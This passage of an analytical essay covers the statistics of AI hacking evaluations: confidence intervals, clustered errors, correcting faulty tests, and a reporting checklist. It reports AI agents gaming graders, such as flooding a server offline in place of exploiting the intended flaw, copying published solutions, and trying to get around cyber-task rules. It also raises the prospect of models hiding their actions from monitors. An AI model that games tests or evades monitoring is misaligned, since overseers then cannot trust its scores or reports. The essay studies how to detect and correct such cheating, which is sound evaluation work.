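Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, which gives Wilson intervals of 11–60% and 31–83%. Combined by a standard method, these intervals imply that the newer version's true success rate could be anywhere from 12 percentage points lower than the earlier version's to 60 points higher.

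More runs would narrow these intervals, provided that no run benefits from traces of earlier ones. A hundred successes in a hundred runs would raise the lower limit to 96%, but only for that one network.

### Twelve runs on one network

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator might have used. The same reasoning works for networks. If an agent makes K attempts on each of N networks, the variance of its average success rate (the square of the standard error) is

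(V + W/K)/N.

V measures how much the agent's true success rate varies between networks, and W measures how much single attempts on the same network vary by chance. Extra attempts on the same networks reduce only the part of the error that depends on W.

In Miller's example, true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The table uses those values.

| Networks | Runs on each | Standard error, percentage points |
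|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 12 | 31 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 29 |
| 4 | 3 | 19 |
| 12 | 1 | 14 |

Twelve runs on one network are therefore a sample of only one network. More runs there could not lower the standard error from 31 points to below 29, while spreading the same 12 runs over 12 networks would lower it to 14. The true V may be smaller or larger than in this example, and evaluators can't estimate it from runs on Zero Energy alone.

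An evaluator with several networks has to allow for the fact that runs on the same network tend to succeed or fail together. A clustered standard error does this:

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × Σ(xᵢ − q)(xⱼ − q).

Here n is the total number of runs, and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs on the same network. If both runs in a pair score above average, or both score below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive and the error grows.

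Suppose an agent attempts each of ten networks 12 times, succeeding every time on six and never on the other four. Its success rate is 60%. The ordinary standard error is 4.5 points, which gives an interval of 51–69%. Clustering the runs by network raises the standard error to 15.5 points and widens the interval to about 30–90%, because the 120 runs contain no more information than ten runs, one per network.

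Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Hacking ranges may show a similar effect, since GPT-5.5's results on AgentCyberRange varied widely between networks.

The formula doesn't work for a single network, because the deviations from the average cancel out and the result is close to zero. It is also unreliable for a few networks. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were too small in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals. An ordinary clustered interval from AgentCyberRange's eight networks would probably be too narrow.

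Even a narrow confidence interval applies only to networks like the ones in the sample. If evaluators build 50 ranges and none has a security team, the results may be precise but still overestimate the AI's success against companies that have one.

### Correcting for a faulty test

The coupling bound limits the transfer gap using output alone, but for long attacks it rules out very little. Evaluators can also compare outcomes on the test target and the real system. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is using a test that misses some cases and gives false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for these errors in 1978.

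For a hacking test, the correction uses four quantities:

- p is the share of real tasks that the agent would solve on the real systems, which is what the evaluator wants to know.
- q is the share of tasks that the test records as solved.
- s is the share of really solvable tasks that the test records as solved. The remaining 1 − s are false failures.
- f is the share of really unsolvable tasks that the test records as solved. These are false successes.

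Recorded successes come from both kinds of task. The solvable ones contribute sp and the unsolvable ones contribute f(1 − p), so

q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Suppose the test records success on 60% of tasks. The evaluator doesn't know the exact error rates but has reason to believe that s is between 0.8 and 1.0 and f is between 0 and 0.3.

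| | f = 0 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8 | p = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 | p = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 |
| s = 1.0 | p = 0.60/1.00 = 0.60 | p = 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 |

The real success rate is therefore between about 43% and 75%. Running the test more often wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes entirely from not knowing s and f.

Suppose a test records as solved a fraction s = 0.8 of the tasks an agent could really solve, and a fraction f = 0.3 of the tasks it couldn't. If the agent could really solve 60 out of 100 tasks, the test records 48 of those as solved, plus 12 of the other 40, so the measured total of 60 happens to be correct. If the next model could really solve 80, the test would record 64 + 6 = 70. The real improvement of 20 points would look like 10, because the test multiplies every difference by s − f, which is 0.5 here.

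The correction reverses this shrinkage, so it magnifies any error in q. An error of 3 points in the measured rate becomes 6 points in the corrected rate if s − f is 0.5, and 30 points if s − f is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. If s equals f, the score is the same whatever the agent's real ability, and no correction is possible.

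### Where s and f come from

An evaluator can estimate s and f only from matched tasks, in which the same agent attempts the same goal on the test target and the real system, with the same budget. Such pairs are rare. Roh and colleagues' experiment with ARTEX comes close, though its real applications were laboratory ones. In three of the 37 tasks, ARTEX succeeded only on the real application, and in another three it succeeded only on the clone. Combined with its overall totals, these counts imply that s was about 0.84 and f about 0.17. Both estimates probably exaggerate the clone's errors, because some mismatches may be due to chance.

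Small sets of matched tasks leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks that the agent can really solve and 20 that it can't, and the test records 18 and 3 of them as solved. Then s is 0.90 and f is 0.15, and a measured rate of 60% gives a corrected rate that is also 60%. But the Wilson intervals are 0.70–0.97 for s and 0.05–0.36 for f, and with the most extreme combinations of those values, the real rate could be anywhere from 39% to 85%. Allowing for how unlikely those combinations are narrows the range to roughly 47–73%, but neither range includes the sampling error in the measured 60%.

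Most recent work on this correction concerns language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's error rates from answers with known labels and gives a confidence interval for the corrected score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments by different reviewers are similar. In a check on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. The paper then corrects the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

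To get an interval, they recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of whole papers, with all the comments on each, and new values of s and f. An evaluator could do the same with whole networks instead of papers, so one interval would cover all three uncertainties. This would require many networks, because Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling methods also give intervals that are too narrow for small samples.

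The study of AI reviewers had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same on all 65,704 pairs as on the 164. The equivalent assumption for hacking tests, that s and f stay the same from one model to the next, is doubtful. Suppose an evaluator measures s = 0.9 and f = 0 with an older model, then tests a new model that can solve 80% of the real tasks. The new model is better at noticing that a target is artificial and often quits when it does, so its s is only 0.6. The test records 48%, and the old correction raises this to 53%, still 27 points too low. The evaluator needs new matched tasks for each model, or at least a range for s wide enough to allow for such changes.

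The error rates also have to come from tasks of the same size as the ones being corrected. Error rates for exploiting single vulnerabilities can't correct a success rate for taking over whole networks, where one false failure early on can end the attack. *Catching One in Five* (2026) acknowledges this kind of mismatch in its own example and treats the corrected figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

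The same paper shows why the correction fails when a test detects nothing. An automated judge reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When q = 0, the corrected rate can't be above zero, whatever the true rate is. A hacking score of zero has the same problem, so it is better to report the Wilson upper limit and look for the cause of the failures. The correction couldn't be computed at all for Honeyval's decoys. No exploit can succeed on them, so a check of the target would make s and f both zero, and the formula would become 0/0.

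### Control tasks and the state of the target

Evaluators can rule out some sources of error even without matched real systems. Control tasks help show what caused a failure. Honeyval's working applications showed that its agents had the skill to break in, and the hardened condition in *Optional Traps* showed that the thefts stopped even without a decoy.

Evaluators can also use a control target with no known weakness to bound one source of false successes, errors by the scoring program. If the program records no successes in 80 such runs, the Wilson upper limit for its false alarm rate on that target is about 5%. This limit doesn't cover false successes from other causes, such as missing defenders, and the control doesn't show how the agent would do on larger or better protected systems.

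Evaluators can limit errors caused by an agent's false claims by scoring the attack from the target's state. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, a program watches a server running the flawed software for a particular effect, such as a new file or a crash, so an agent can't pass by reporting an attack that didn't work.

A model can pass a hacking test without using the intended flaw. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, caused the required effect in some other way. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead it sent so much random data that the server stopped responding.

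Flooding the server until it goes offline is a false success if the score is meant to measure skill at exploiting the flaw. If the claim is only that the model can knock this server offline, the success is real, though a company's server might withstand the same flood.

### Reading the transcripts

CAISI found these cases by having a language model search its old evaluation logs, which record the agents' commands and replies, for cheating. People confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported in November 2025. Some of the cases are what CAISI calls grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task, as on CVE-Bench. The others are solution contamination, in which an agent uses information that it wouldn't have in the situation the test represents.

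Solution contamination occurred on Cybench because its challenges come from past hacking competitions, whose contestants and organisers often publish solutions online. On the 40 tasks CAISI examined, GPT-5 found and used a published solution three times and o3 did so once. In another case, agents found an answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Counting these as successes would overstate how well the models could attack real companies, whose networks have no published walkthroughs.

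Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. The number of attempts is therefore a poor estimate of how much cheating raised the score.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how it improved its search for cheating. CAISI began with reviewing models that flagged too much, so that they would miss less, and people then removed the false alarms. It gave the models the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating, and combined the verdicts of several models. It also changed its cyber evaluations so that agents can now install software and visit approved websites, but not browse freely.

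Loopholes in an evaluation's rules can cause false successes, but rules that forbid what real attackers do can also cause false failures. Some of CAISI's old rules were too strict in this way. Its CVE-Bench instructions limited agents to the files they were given and banned them from looking up more details of the vulnerability online. A human researcher would often download the flawed program's source code and study it, so CAISI now allows agents to do that.

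An evaluator who finds cheating can report a range of scores. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, six of them by a shortcut. Without the shortcut, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of those six, so the corrected score lies between 54% and 60%. Deleting the six tasks gives 54 of 94, or 57%, but this assumes the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest.

Transcript review can also reveal false failures. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faults in tool use, neither of which shows that a model lacks hacking skill.

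Transcript review can miss cheating, and CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed some. In an AISI study, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules of cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop reports that AISI can currently detect cheating by combining human review with monitoring by language models, but that future models may hide their actions better. Even when a model doesn't cheat, its transcript can't show what would have happened on a different target, such as one with defenders.

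### Changing one feature at a time

An evaluator can learn how much a missing feature matters by adding it and changing nothing else. The AgentTrap experiment did this with a decoy and left the real flaw open in every condition. Hicks and colleagues similarly recommend that people who build training environments for defensive agents start with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its essential structure, then restore realism step by step and check the simulation against real software.

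Comparing runs with and without a feature can be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 60% to 40%, an evaluator needs about 95 independent runs with the feature and 95 without it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 95 runs would cost about $16,000 for each version of the range. Using the same networks in both versions can reduce the number of runs needed, because a network that is hard in one is probably hard in the other. Miller shows that pairing scores removes a third of the variance in an example where their correlation is 0.5.

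Effects measured separately may not add up. For example, an agent might succeed in 90% of runs when it starts inside an undefended network, 60% when a security team is added, and 70% when it starts outside with no security team. Subtracting both drops from 90% predicts 40% with both changes, but the real figure might be 20% if breaking in from outside also alerts the defenders. The only way to find out is to test both changes together. Even then, evaluators can't measure the effect of a feature they never noticed was missing.

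### Larger budgets

An agent may fail only because its time or money has run out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using seven benchmarks, two of them about hacking. They allowed up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per attempt on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and up to 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued.

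Larger compute budgets substantially raised scores on the hacking benchmarks and in several other fields. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so results from a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what the best models can do. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend plotting score against the amount of computation. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound on what that set-up can achieve.

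GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. A limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of the runs, lowering the success rate from 100% to 50% or less.

Raising the budget reduces false failures of this kind, but on a range without a security team it can increase false successes. In AISI's tests, a program reported whether the agents had completed the task, which may also have raised scores because the agents knew when to keep trying. A flat curve may reflect a limit on the number of steps rather than on the model's ability.

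### Expert judgement

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that experts can use to assess whether a set of tasks covers what real attackers have to do. Before any model attempts a scenario, the scenario's designers divide it into steps and rate how difficult each step would be for a human. The system covers six skills, including reconnaissance, staying hidden and planning. Written descriptions define each rating, and a colleague reviews the ratings.

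For example, Irregular scored a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group that many governments and researchers link to Russian intelligence. The whole exercise scored 5.4, in the medium band of a scale that normally ends at 10. The hardest step, moving to a second machine with stolen credentials, scored 3.4, and staying hidden added almost nothing to its difficulty. An evaluator could conclude that success on this exercise would be weak evidence that a model can avoid detection.

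This kind of review shows which skills the tasks hardly test, which limits errors from a poor choice of environment. It doesn't estimate the transfer gap. Irregular also calls the scale subjective, and its FrontierCyber results suggest that difficulty for people may not match difficulty for models.

Experts can also suggest plausible ranges for s and f when there are no matched tasks. The corrected rate is then only as accurate as their guesses, and the router error on Zero Energy shows that even specialists can misjudge a range.

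### Claims limited to stated conditions

An evaluator who can't estimate the transfer gap can avoid claiming anything about it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says in its abstract that the developers' cyber safeguards were off and that the results don't reflect the models' performance with safeguards on. Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would first have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace any defenders. These statements, along with AISI's other caveats about Zero Energy, limit its claim to one its runs can support.

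Limiting a claim prevents the evaluator from overstating the evidence, but it doesn't reduce any of the three uncertainties. A company that wants to know its risk still has to judge how much its network differs from the range. Other people can also leave out the conditions when they repeat the result, so the most important ones belong in the same sentence as the score.

### A minimal reporting checklist

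CAISI asks evaluators to publish their test configurations and their methods of transcript review, even when they can't share the transcripts. Miller asks for the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Adding what a reader needs to judge the transfer gap gives a short list:

1. **Target:** what produces its replies, how many separate targets there were, and how the evaluator chose them.
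2. **Task:** the goal, the agent's starting position, and the information and access it had.
3. **Agent:** the model version, the software running it, the state of its safeguards, and its limits on time, tokens and money.
4. **Runs:** attempts and successes on each target, every excluded or interrupted run, and how the evaluator reset the target and the agent.
5. **Chance:** a Wilson or Bayesian interval for each target, and an interval that allows for clustering if there are several.
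6. **Scoring:** what the scoring program checked, and whether it accepted unplanned routes.
7. **Transcripts:** who or what reviewed them, how many successes involved cheating, and the score with and without those successes.
8. **Controls:** the same agent's results on a working target and on one with no known weakness.
9. **Transfer:** the assumed ranges for s and f, the evidence for them, and the resulting range for p, or a plain statement that s and f are unknown.
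10. **Missing features:** defenders, users and anything else the target lacks, with the likely direction of each error.
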